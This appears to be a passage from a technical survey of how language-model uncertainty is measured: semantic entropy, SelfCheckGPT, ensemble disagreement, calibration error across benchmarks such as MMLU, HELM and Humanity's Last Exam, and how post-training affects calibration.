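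Farquhar and colleagues, including all three people who wrote the 2023 paper, published a larger test in *Nature*. It focused on confabulations, which they defined as claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed. This category is narrower than "hallucination", the usual word for a model's false statements. When asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, for example, a model sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes gave G12D.

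The experiments covered six models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and five datasets: trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and elementary maths problems. The models had to answer in a sentence without any supporting passage. Each model answered 400 test questions from each dataset, and the entropy was calculated from ten samples per question. The table gives the average AUROC over the 30 combinations of model and dataset.

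| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Entropy by wording | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.687 |

The classifier is a simplified form of P(IK). Like P(IK) in 2022, it performed worse when its training and test questions came from different datasets. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it is not trained on graded answers. In this respect, it kept the main advantage of ensembles under dataset shift.

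For longer texts, the team asked GPT-4 to write biographies of 21 people who had a Wikipedia page but little other coverage online. They used a language model to split the biographies into 150 factual claims, because sampling each sentence again might produce one version about a person's family and another about their job. The model also wrote questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the team calculated the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim. Semantic entropy ranked the claims better than P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true, though P(True) did slightly better once the system withheld more than a fifth of the claims.

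Farquhar and colleagues concluded that language models are even better at "knowing what they don't know" than the Anthropic team had argued. The comparison with P(True) supports this, because the samples contained information about the models' errors that was missing from their answers to direct questions.

### SelfCheckGPT

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) applied the same reasoning to whole passages from systems where only the generated text is available. Mark Gales had also co-written the study of translation ensembles and the 2021 paper on calibrating ensemble members. *SelfCheckGPT* cites the translation ensembles, self-consistency, the Anthropic study and semantic entropy.

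The system writes a passage, and the researchers then sample 20 more passages from the same prompt. For each sentence in the first passage, they measure how well the 20 samples support it. They tried five ways of doing this:

- measuring how similar the sentence is to the closest sentence in each sample
- writing multiple-choice questions about the sentence and checking whether the samples lead to the same answers
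- looking for words that hardly occur in the samples
- using an inference model to estimate whether each sample contradicts the sentence
- asking a language model whether each sample supports the sentence

In the last version, "yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5. If 15 samples support a sentence and five do not, its score is 0.25. Higher scores mean the sentence is more likely to be false.

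The team tested the method on 238 passages that GPT-3 had written in the style of Wikipedia, mostly about individual people. Annotators judged 40% of the 1,908 sentences seriously wrong, 33% partly wrong and 27% accurate. Because most sentences contained errors, the team reported the area under the precision–recall curve, which is not comparable with AUROC. Random guessing scores 73 for finding inaccurate sentences and 27 for finding accurate ones. The last column gives the correlation between each method's score for a whole passage and the annotators' rating.

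| Method | Finding inaccurate sentences | Finding accurate sentences | Correlation for passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's own token probabilities | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.57 |
| Rare words | 85.6 | 58.5 | 0.65 |
| Inference model | 92.5 | 66.1 | 0.74 |
| Asking a language model | 93.4 | 67.1 | 0.78 |

With four samples, the correlation was 0.76, nearly the same as with 20. Estimating GPT-3's probabilities with a different model, LLaMA, worked much worse than using GPT-3's own.

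Manakul and colleagues also replaced the samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article. This barely helped with finding inaccurate sentences in general, but it raised the score from 53 to 65 on the harder task of finding seriously wrong sentences in passages that were not entirely made up. The correlation for passages rose to 0.86. Comparing a model's answer with its other samples therefore recovers much, but not all, of the information in an outside source.

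### Predicting semantic entropy from internal activity

Generating ten samples per question takes a lot of time and compute. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) avoids this by training a linear probe on a language model's internal activity. The training labels come from calculating semantic entropy in the usual way for a set of questions and marking each result as high or low. Once trained, the probe can estimate from a single answer whether a new question has high semantic entropy, and one version does so before the model has written anything.

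Unlike P(IK), the probes need no graded answers, only the variation among the model's sampled answers. Because they learn to reproduce semantic entropy, they should share its main limitation.

### What one model's samples leave out

Suppose four separately trained language models answer a question about where a minor composer was born. Two always answer Graz, and the other two always answer Linz. The ensemble's disagreement is 0.69 nats, a clear warning. A user who has only one of these models and samples it ten times will get the same town every time, so the semantic entropy will be zero.

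Sampling from one model measures only the first part of the entropy split, the uncertainty within a member, and misses the disagreement between members. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) made this explicit by deriving semantic entropy as an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. Kuhn and colleagues had left out epistemic uncertainty because it is hard to estimate for very large models.

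The label "aleatoric" is a little too narrow, however, because samples can also vary when a model lacks knowledge, as with the question about the television series *To Serve and Protect*. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) proves that the average entropy of a fully calibrated model is the sum of the uncertainty that nobody could remove and the information in the context that the model fails to use. So the variation among a single model's samples can include its own ignorance, provided that its probabilities reflect that ignorance. This is probably why semantic entropy works so well on trivia.

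The substitution makes a difference when a model is confidently wrong:

| How the models behave | Samples from one model | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Each model varies between answers | Varied | Varied |
| Each model is certain, but they give different answers | Identical | Varied |
| All models are certain of the same wrong answer | Identical | Identical |

Popular misconceptions in the training data can produce the case in the last row, which neither method detects. Farquhar and colleagues stated that semantic entropy does not help when a model is consistently wrong because of its training data or systematic reasoning failures. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) notes the same limitation in SelfCheckGPT.

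Semantic entropy can also be high when every answer is correct. If a model's sampled answers to "Name any prime number smaller than 100" are 2, 7, 13 and 41, each is in its own group.

### Consistent errors in recent models

Two studies from 2026 measured how much this limitation matters. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) examined long answers from four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. An unsupported claim made the next claim more likely to be unsupported, and this effect grew with model size. Chakrabarti compared the semantic entropy of the first unsupported claim in a run with that of the claims directly after it.

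| Model size (billions of parameters) | First claim: semantic entropy | Following claims: semantic entropy | First claims | Following claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.365 | 0.264 | 763 | 4,588 |
| 1.7 | 0.296 | 0.204 | 737 | 2,754 |
| 4 | 0.306 | 0.203 | 708 | 2,110 |
| 8 | 0.255 | 0.167 | 650 | 1,448 |

Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on the claims that followed, although they made up nearly four-fifths of the total. This is because a model continues from what it has already written. Once it has given a politician the wrong party, for instance, a wrong list of colleagues follows naturally. The model's uncertainty about the next token halved within one token of the first mistake, while its divergence from a larger reference model took three to five tokens to halve.

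Chakrabarti describes such detectors as blind to the later mistakes, but the table doesn't support so strong a claim. The scores fell by about a third, and the table compares unsupported claims only with one another. Whether a detector can still find the later mistakes depends on how far their scores remain above those of supported claims.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, tested persistent errors more directly. They asked each question in 30 different wordings, with several instructions and five sampling settings, and sorted the wrong answers into three types:

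- A **semantic illusion** is an error that at least one of these variations corrects. The model has the knowledge but does not always use it.
- A **confabulation** is an error that none of them corrects and that the model always states without doubt.
- **Expressed uncertainty** covers questions that the model never gets right but on which it at least once says that it is unsure.

Farquhar and colleagues had used "confabulation" for errors that change from sample to sample, while Kim and colleagues use it for errors that persist. Gal is an author of both papers.

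They then re-evaluated 14 recent methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations on two language models. The detectors gave higher scores to expressed uncertainty than to either kind of confident error. A warning is least useful for expressed uncertainty, because the user can already see that the answer may be wrong. Persistent errors were also the hardest type to fix, even when the researchers supplied outside knowledge. The researchers expect this problem to grow, because as models learn to express uncertainty, a larger share of the remaining errors will be confident ones, which output-based measures are worst at detecting.

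The three labels depend on the variations tested, so an error that persists across 30 rewordings might disappear with the 31st. But labels based on about ten rewordings already largely matched those from the full set.

### Proposed remedies

One response is to use information that sampling discards. The softmax depends only on the differences between raw scores, so the scores 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as 12, 11 and 10. In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) group sampled answers by meaning but measure uncertainty from the raw scores. Semantic entropy is zero for every question on which all ten samples say the same thing, but the raw scores can still differ between those questions. Ma and colleagues report significantly better detection of hallucinations, including in cases where semantic entropy fails.

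Kim and colleagues found that comparing the meanings of answers worked best for errors that a rewording could correct, while signals from the model's internal activity were more informative for persistent errors. This fits the theory, since a persistent error leaves no variation in the answers to measure.

However, access to a model's internals does not guarantee better detection. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors, including SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy, on 17 datasets that ranged from trivia to code and software tool use. Methods with more access to the model performed best, but the gains were not robust, and performance depended heavily on the task and the language model. The study also excluded answers in which the model abstained, which removes some of the easy cases that Kim and colleagues objected to.

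### How much a real ensemble would reveal

None of these remedies measures whether another model trained on the same data would disagree. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured this with already released language models. Some families, such as Pythia, include versions that differ only in their random seed. For others, they paired similar models, such as Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models of about the same size. They also trained a family of small models that predict one character at a time.

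Their measure starts from the log loss on the next token. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because nobody could predict the next word of a text perfectly. The rest divides into two parts:

average member's loss − unavoidable loss = (average member's loss − ensemble's loss) + (ensemble's loss − unavoidable loss).

The first part on the right is the improvement from combining the members. It is zero if they all agree, so the researchers call it the visible part of epistemic uncertainty. The second part, which no measure of disagreement can detect, is the error that remains after combining them, including the mistakes that all members share.

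Suppose two models have an average loss of 2.0, their ensemble has a loss of 1.9, and the unavoidable loss is 1.5. The models' average loss is 0.5 higher than it has to be. Comparing them with their ensemble detects 0.1 of this excess, or 20%, and misses the other 0.4.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared models of different sizes on web text from August 2026, which was too recent for most of the models to have trained on. The visible part shrank as models grew, roughly in proportion to

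N^(−γ), with γ between about 0.08 and 0.20,

where N is the number of parameters. A model with ten times as many parameters therefore has 17% to 37% less disagreement. The invisible part shrank faster, with exponents between 0.17 and 0.33, or 32% to 53% for each tenfold increase. For the Qwen models, the exponents were 0.118 and 0.276. If the two models in the example followed the same pattern, a tenfold increase in size would raise the visible share from 20% to about 26%.

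This result gives some support to ensembles at large scale, because they capture a growing share of what the models do not know. They also became more competitive with a single model that has the same total number of parameters. But ensembles can still miss most of the epistemic uncertainty. Agreement within an ensemble is weak evidence that its answer is right, and adding more models of the same kind would not change this.

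Beyond a certain point, longer training and longer context had little effect on the disagreement. Unfamiliar material had a larger effect, and the models disagreed more on specialised text such as chess games, chemical formulas and computer-checked proofs than on ordinary web text, as one would expect from the earlier work on dataset shift.

The size of the invisible part depends on an estimate of the unavoidable loss, which nobody can observe directly. The experiments also test only next-token or next-character prediction, so they do not measure how many false answers an ensemble would catch.

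### Small models as a stand-in

A cheaper ensemble might consist of small models. Many systems already use a small "draft" model to speed up a large one: the draft proposes the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once. Park, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation*, train several drafts on different portions of the data and use them to estimate the large model's uncertainty. They add two quantities:

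uncertainty = disagreement among the drafts + gap between the drafts' average and the large model.

Suppose two drafts give the next token "yes" probabilities of 90% and 50%, for an average of 70%. Their disagreement is 0.15 bits. If the large model also gives "yes" 70%, the gap is zero and the total is 0.15. If the large model gives it 95%, the gap is 0.47 bits and the total rises to 0.61. The gap matters because small models are imperfect copies, and their agreement means little if the large model predicts something else.

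Park and colleagues used draft models with 3 billion parameters to estimate the uncertainty of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K. Their estimates had up to 37% less error than those of competing methods. Their method also detected hallucinations about as well as one that repeatedly runs altered copies of the large model, and it adds almost no computation in systems that already use draft models.

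The reference value behind the 37% is itself an approximation. Park and colleagues could not train several 8-billion-parameter models from scratch, so they made three copies of one model and added a little random noise to each. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that models disagree less when they share more of their training before diverging, and concluded that varying a single model late in training produces much less diverse ensembles. The drafts may therefore accurately predict how much slightly altered copies of one model disagree, but underestimate how much separately trained models would.

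## 2020–2026: Calibration error becomes a language-model score

Researchers mostly judged semantic entropy and similar methods by AUROC, because their scores are not probabilities of being correct. Large benchmarks for language models kept using calibration error. Between 2020 and 2025, it moved from papers about classifiers into benchmark results, where it was reported alongside accuracy. The way it was calculated changed several times under the same name.

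### MMLU

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced the test now known as MMLU in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. The test has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. They ended each prompt with "Answer:" and read off the probabilities that GPT-3 gave to the letters A, B, C and D. The most probable letter counted as the model's answer.

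Hendrycks and colleagues cited Guo and colleagues on miscalibration and the 2019 benchmark on dataset shift. They mainly grouped answers by subject, rather than by confidence as Guo and colleagues had, and compared GPT-3's average confidence in each subject with its accuracy. The two differed by up to 24 percentage points when the prompt contained no worked examples, and by up to 14 points with five. The correlation between confidence and accuracy across subjects was 0.63 without examples and 0.81 with them.

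Overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out in a subject average. Suppose GPT-3 gives half its answers in a subject 90% confidence and the other half 30%, and gets 60% of each half right. Its average confidence and its accuracy are both 60%, so it looks perfectly calibrated on the subject, although its confidence is 30 points too high on the first half and 30 points too low on the second.

The MMLU paper also used the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, for which it cited "Verified Uncertainty Calibration":

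RMS calibration error = √( Σᵦ (nᵦ/N) · (accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ)² )

where nᵦ is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Squaring the gaps gives large ones more weight than they have in ECE. On elementary mathematics without worked examples, GPT-3's RMS error was 19.4%.

### BIG-bench and HELM

BIG-bench (2022) is a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by hundreds of researchers. Its organisers compared many models and found that calibration improved with model size. Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* then used BIG-bench's multiple-choice tasks for its own calibration tests and found no noticeable correlation across those tasks between a model's accuracy and its calibration.

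The Anthropic team documented its choices unusually well. It sorted answers into ten equally filled bins. For ECE it counted only the model's top option, to match other work, but its calibration charts included the probabilities of all the options. Counting all the options can change the ECE a great deal. Suppose a model gives its top option 70% on every four-option question and the others 10% each, and its top option is right half the time. Counting only the top option gives an ECE of 0.20. The other three options are each correct 16.7% of the time on average, a gap of only 6.7 points, so counting all four halves the ECE to 0.10. The team also reported the RMS version, which it considered better motivated in theory but less widely used.

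*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM, 2022) compared 30 models on seven measures, including calibration. It covered 16 kinds of task and reported calibration for all but the two summarisation tasks. It cited Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues and Guo and colleagues for ECE, and used ten equally filled bins. Percy Liang co-authored both HELM and the 2020 study of selective question answering.

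HELM also drew on research on abstention, citing El-Yaniv and Wiener. It reported accuracy on the 10% of answers with the highest confidence and average accuracy over all levels of coverage. HELM kept these scores separate from ECE because many models assigned lower confidence to harder examples even when their probabilities were miscalibrated.

The HELM team tested models on inputs with typing errors and other small changes, but did not carry over the 2019 work's tests under distribution shift, which would have required tasks with labelled domains and information about each model's training data. HELM's calibration scores therefore cover only ordinary test questions.

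Calibration on one task was a poor predictor of calibration on a similar one. More accurate models were usually better calibrated on OpenBookQA, a set of common-sense questions (correlation above 0.8), but worse calibrated on HellaSwag, another common-sense test (correlation above 0.85 between accuracy and calibration error).

Other researchers soon copied HELM's version. *ChEF* (2023), a test suite for models that handle images and text, cites HELM and uses the same ten equally filled bins.

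### Humanity's Last Exam

By 2025, leading models scored above 90% on MMLU. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 2,500 much harder questions from nearly 1,000 experts for *Humanity's Last Exam*. Dan Hendrycks, who had led the work on MMLU, was a senior author.

Humanity's Last Exam required each model to give an explanation, an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. Another model, o3-mini, compared the answer with the reference and extracted the stated confidence. The code for the RMS calibration error came from PixMix, a method for training image classifiers that Dan Hendrycks had also helped develop. The formula was therefore close to the classifier version, but the confidence was now a number the model wrote.

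The table shows some of the results, along with later ones for Gemini 3 Pro from *HLE-Verified* (2026), which checked the exam and revised faulty items.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89% | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | 84% | 88% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | 8.5% | 73% | 82% |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | 13.4% | 80% | 93% |
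| Gemini 3 Pro, original exam | 40.4% | 56% | 96% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, revised exam | 48.2% | 49% | 97% |

The sums are all high because, on a test like this, calibration error mostly restates the gap between average confidence and accuracy. Suppose a model is right 10% of the time and always about 90% confident. Its confidence exceeds its accuracy in every bin, so no errors cancel, and

ECE = Σᵦ (nᵦ/N) · (confidenceᵦ − accuracyᵦ) = average confidence − accuracy = 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80.

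Changing the bins does not change ECE as long as the model remains overconfident in all of them. Ranking every right answer above every wrong one would hardly change it either. If the model gave its right answers 98% confidence and its wrong ones 89%, its ECE would still be about 0.80. RMS calibration error is never smaller than ECE, and the two are equal when the gap between confidence and accuracy is the same in every bin. For a model that is overconfident in every bin, accuracy plus RMS calibration error is therefore an upper limit on average confidence, and usually close to it.

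The revised exam shows this effect. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose by 7.8 points and its calibration error fell by 7 points, although the model had not become better at judging its own answers. On the revised items alone, accuracy rose from 19% to 49% and calibration error fell from 74% to 45%.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues against using calibration error to measure hallucination. A model that always gave false answers with 0% confidence would have an error of 0%, while one that always gave true answers with 0% confidence would have an error of 100%.

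The choice of questions probably made the scores worse, because Phan and colleagues accepted questions that the leading models of the time had failed. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 90% confidence to 1,000 answers and gets 900 right. On a test that keeps only the 100 questions it missed, its calibration error is 90%. However, models that were not used for screening, such as Grok 2 and o3-mini, also had calibration errors of 73% to 87%. Screening is therefore unlikely to explain all of the error, although these models may share many mistakes with the screening models.

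The judge also recorded 100% confidence whenever a reply contained no confidence score, so a model that declined to answer and gave no number would count as completely confident and wrong.

### Four ingredients

The versions of calibration error described so far differ in what counts as one prediction, where the confidence comes from, how answers are grouped, and who decides whether an answer is correct.

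| Source | One prediction | Confidence | Grouping | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Label for an image or document | Highest softmax probability | 15 bins of equal width | Dataset label |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Choice of a letter | Probability of the letter | Subject, or RMS over bins | Answer key |
| *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* | Top option only | Probability of the letter | Ten equally filled bins | Answer key |
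| Phan and colleagues | A written answer | Stated percentage | RMS over bins | Another language model |
| Nakkiran and colleagues | Most common meaning among samples | Share of samples with that meaning | Smooth average, no bins | Reference answer, after another model shortens the text |

The source of the confidence alone can change the result completely. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right: 42 of the first 50 and 18 of the other 50. Three researchers measure its confidence in these same answers:

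- The first asks for a percentage, and the model always says 90%.
- The second takes the probability of each answer's text. This is 50% for the first group and 20% for the second, because the model divides its probability among several wordings.
- The third samples the model repeatedly and takes the share of samples with the same meaning. This is 90% for the first group and 40% for the second.

| Source of confidence | First 50 (84% right) | Other 50 (36% right) | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
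|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 90% | 90% | 0.30 | 0.330 | 0.50 |
| Probability of the text | 50% | 20% | 0.25 | 0.253 | 0.75 |
| Share of samples | 90% | 40% | 0.05 | 0.185 | 0.75 |

The stated percentage and the text probability have similar ECEs, but the first is too high and the second is too low. The stated percentage is useless for deciding which questions to withhold. The text probability ranks the answers exactly as well as the share of samples does, so an engineer with some labelled answers could correct it.

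### Stated confidence, token probabilities and samples

Asking for a percentage avoids several practical problems with token probabilities. The HELM team left out calibration results for AI21 Labs' models because the company's service returned wrong probabilities. For reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, the average token probability over the whole response mostly reflects the reasoning. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, therefore also tested the average probability of the tokens in the final answer. But the reasoning has usually determined the answer by then, so a high probability may be only weak evidence that the reasoning was right.

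Measuring confidence as the share of samples that give an answer avoids the problem of wording, but the result depends on the sampling temperature. A 60/40 split between two one-token answers at a temperature of 1 becomes 69/31 at 0.5, although the model's knowledge has not changed. Using this measure, Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step first.

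*Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* (2022) compared GPT-3 with a BERT-based system trained on labelled answers. The two had similar accuracy on questions from real Google searches, but among each system's 10% most confident answers, GPT-3 was right 83.1% of the time and the BERT system 60.1%. With text probability and agreement between samples as its confidence measures, GPT-3 was better calibrated than the BERT system, especially on unfamiliar test sets. Its calibration was also about the same whichever dataset the examples in its prompt came from.

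Some researchers worry that stated percentages are too coarse, since models favour round numbers. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) found that a model can be well calibrated despite this. Given a police officer's written account of a crash, two frontier models estimated the probability that each of various facts about the crash was true. Human readers supplied the correct labels for 2,465 pairs of account and fact. One model used 79 distinct values, fewer than the other's 87, but had a calibration error of 0.3%. The other frontier model had an error of 2.3%, and a specialised model that outputs probabilities directly had an error of 2.8%.

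The difference from Gemini 3 Pro's 56% comes mostly from the tests. The crash study used a much easier task, and its probabilities were for whether a fact was true, while the exam's were for whether the model's own answer was right. A frontier model's calibration error on one test therefore doesn't carry over to another.

### How the grouping and the judge affect the score

Equally filled bins suit token probabilities because hardly any two are identical. Stated percentages often repeat, so a program that fills bins equally must split identical values between them. Suppose a calibrated model states 60% for all 100 of its answers. Putting them all in one bin gives an ECE of about zero, while splitting them into ten bins of ten gives about 0.12 through chance variation alone.

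Repeated confidence values can also help, because a researcher with enough answers can check the accuracy at each value without bins. The same is true of the recalibrated classifiers of Kumar and colleagues.

The judge matters most on hard questions, where even experts disagree. When Phan and colleagues had experts check a sample of their exam, the final disagreement rate was 15.4%. If the experts were right in all those cases, a model that answered every question correctly with 100% confidence would still appear to have a calibration error of about 15%.

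Zollo and colleagues tried to fit confidence without a judge to grade the answers. They generated two answers to each unlabelled question and recorded only whether the answers agreed. A single comparison gives little information about a question, so the method pools questions with similar text probabilities. If the two answers agree on 150 of 200 such questions, it assigns those questions 75% confidence. They proved that, given enough questions, this confidence matches the chance that another sample would agree. The proof does not directly address correctness, because a model can make the same mistake consistently. In tests with nine reasoning models on five tasks, the method still substantially reduced calibration error measured against the correct answers.

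### SmoothECE, the Brier score and separate ranking scores

SmoothECE, which Jarosław Błasiok and Preetum Nakkiran proposed in 2023, measures calibration error without bins. At each point on the confidence scale, it averages the errors of nearby predictions, giving closer ones more weight. It then adds up the sizes of these averages across the scale. The method uses the data to set how wide a range counts as nearby, choosing the width that equals the resulting calibration error.

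Nixon and colleagues constructed 1,000 predictions whose ECE was 0.003 or 0.47 depending on the bins. SmoothECE gives about 0.10 for the same predictions, regardless of bin boundaries. But it corrects only the dependence on binning. A model that gives every answer a confidence equal to its average accuracy still scores close to zero, and a different source of confidence or a faulty answer key still changes the result.

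The Brier score needs no bins either, and it rewards a model for separating right answers from wrong ones. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses it to score stated confidence on four-option questions. When a model refuses to answer, the test picks a random option and assigns 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would favour models that refuse the hardest questions. This penalises a refusal much less than the 100% that the exam's judge fills in.

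*ConfidenceBench* compares models with a guesser that picks at random and always states 25% confidence. The guesser's expected Brier score is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. Model A from the first section is just as well calibrated and far more often right, but its score of 0.24 is worse because its uncertainty term is larger. A table reporting all three parts of Murphy's decomposition would make this clear.

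The Brier score was also better for Model A, which could not rank its answers at all, than for Model B, which ranked them perfectly. This is the best argument for reporting ranking separately, as the HELM team did with its abstention scores and Zollo and colleagues did by reporting AUROC alongside ECE and the Brier score. Readers also need to know the model's accuracy and how the researchers obtained its confidence.

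## 2022–2026: Post-training disturbs calibration

Anthropic's 2022 results on P(True) and P(IK) came from base models, but nearly everyone who uses a language model uses a post-trained one. Researchers can measure how post-training affects a model's confidence by asking a base model and its post-trained version the same questions.

### Early results from Anthropic and OpenAI

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* reports a "quick experiment" on a model that Anthropic had post-trained with human feedback to be helpful and harmless. The model's confidence was very badly calibrated, but dividing the logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. With two options, that temperature lowers a confidence of 97% to 80%.

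The result did not surprise the team, because reinforcement learning concentrates a model's probability on the outputs that earn the most reward. Anthropic had seen a similar effect in tests of gender bias, where post-trained models scored much like a base model sampled at a lower temperature.

Since one temperature worked on all three tests, post-training had probably made the probabilities too extreme in roughly the same way on each, while largely preserving their order. The experiment covered only one kind of post-training. The team warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that a temperature could not correct.

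OpenAI published a similar comparison when it released GPT-4 in 2023. On a subset of MMLU, it plotted the probability that the model gave to each lettered option against how often that option was right. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.7% for the pre-trained model and 7.4% for the post-trained one. Both models answered the same questions, so question difficulty cannot explain the difference. But the plots do not show which step of post-training raised the error, whether temperature scaling would have corrected it, or whether the calibration of free-form answers also changed. They also count all four options, which can make the ECE much smaller than counting only the model's top choice.

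Post-trained models can still be fairly well calibrated. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on official practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. The answers that GPT-4 gave an average probability of 96% were right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

Some later OpenAI models often gave extreme probabilities. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that GPT-4o Mini had a raw confidence of exactly 100% on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o on 22.7%. A fitted correction still brought the average ECE below 5% on most of the benchmarks in the study. However, no such correction can rank the answers within that 45.7%, because they all have the same raw confidence.

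### Why a base model can be calibrated over meanings

Pre-training rewards good probabilities for single tokens, so it makes sense that base models are calibrated on multiple-choice letters. It is less obvious why they should also be calibrated about the meaning of a whole sentence. Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple proposed an explanation.

Grouping answers by meaning, as they do to measure confidence, turns a language model into a classifier whose labels are meanings. The probability of a meaning k is the total probability of all the texts that express it:

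π(k) = Σ p(z), over all texts z with meaning k.

The model's confidence is the probability of its top meaning.

Now suppose that the model is right only 60% of the time on questions where its confidence is 70%. A simple adjustment would improve it. Whenever the confidence is 70%, multiply the probability of every text with the top meaning by 0.64, then rescale all the probabilities so that they sum to one. The confidence falls to 60%, and the average log loss for choosing between the top meaning and the rest changes

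from −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696

to −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.673.

The relative probabilities of different wordings of the same meaning don't change, so the loss on the full text also falls by 0.023. Nakkiran and colleagues proved more generally that a model's confidence in its top meaning is perfectly calibrated if and only if no adjustment of this type can lower its log loss.

Pre-training aims to lower the log loss, so a base model should be calibrated if fixing its miscalibration would be an easy way to lower that loss. A language model writes one token at a time, so to make answers that mean "Paris" less likely, it has to change its probabilities from the first token, before it has settled on a wording. Nakkiran and colleagues showed that a small addition to the network can do this if the network can already estimate, at each point in the text, how likely its finished answer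 is to have the most probable meaning. The model therefore has to predict its own answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

The theory thus has three conditions:

- Developers trained the model with the log loss.
- The questions resemble the training data.
- The model can predict, from the question alone, how its own answers will divide among meanings.

The argument is only partly proven. It assumes that pre-training finds every easy improvement, and weaker results offer some support for this. The theory also covers only the top meaning. Calibrating the probabilities of all meanings at once would involve too many possible adjustments for a network to learn.

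The same reasoning helps explain why image classifiers vary so much. Engineers often keep training a classifier while its error rate falls, even after its log loss on new images has started to rise, as it did in one of Guo and colleagues' training runs. Developers of language models watch the log loss and stop before it rises.

### Testing the theory

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 experiments on base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two factual datasets (TriviaQA and SimpleQA) and two maths datasets (GSM8K and the mostly competition-level OpenMathInstruct-2). Each prompt asked for a short answer, a full sentence or, for maths, step-by-step reasoning. They sampled 50 answers per question at a temperature of 1 and measured calibration error with SmoothECE, using a fixed smoothing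 width of 0.05.

Their first prediction was that base models would be calibrated when they answered directly. Nearly all were, including those with fewer than a billion parameters. More accurate base models were no better calibrated, whereas in the earlier multiple-choice tests calibration improved with size.

The second prediction was that reinforcement learning and related methods could break this calibration. Many post-trained models were indeed miscalibrated, usually overconfident. The most informative comparison used three versions of Mistral-7B. The base version and a version fine-tuned to imitate good responses, a method that also uses the log loss, were better calibrated. The third version, which was then trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, was significantly miscalibrated.

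The third prediction was that reasoning could break calibration even in base models, because a model usually cannot predict its final answer to a hard maths problem before working through it. On GSM8K, base models that reasoned were underconfident. For example, if 30 of 50 solutions reach the right answer and the other 20 give various wrong answers, the most common answer is right but has a confidence of only 60%.

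On the competition maths, Qwen3 base models with 4 to 14 billion parameters had calibration errors of 1.7% to 3.1% when they answered directly, while every other combination of model version and prompt had an error between 10% and 95%. An error of 95% means that a model gave the same answer to a question in nearly every sample and that this answer was almost always wrong.

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the third condition directly. They trained small add-ons to five Qwen2.5 base models to output the distribution of the model's final GSM8K answers without reasoning first. Where the add-on did this well, the model was well calibrated. The add-ons did worst for answers that came from step-by-step reasoning, where calibration was also poor.

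The second and third predictions are weaker than the first. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration in those cases but does not rule it out, so a well-calibrated post-trained model would not refute the theory.

### Five pairs of models

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions on about 22,000 factual questions. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. They also counted errors made with at least 95% confidence.

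| Model | Accuracy: base | Post-trained | ECE: base | Post-trained | Confident errors: base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.3% | 41.6% | 9.7% | 37.8% | 97 | 1,366 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9% | 37.9% | 4.2% | 40.0% | 50 | 1,768 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3% | 45.6% | 1.8% | 26.2% | 38 | 596 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 57.7% | 47.6% | 1.7% | 26.4% | 56 | 560 |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.0% | 43.4% | 6.6% | 37.1% | 104 | 2,061 |

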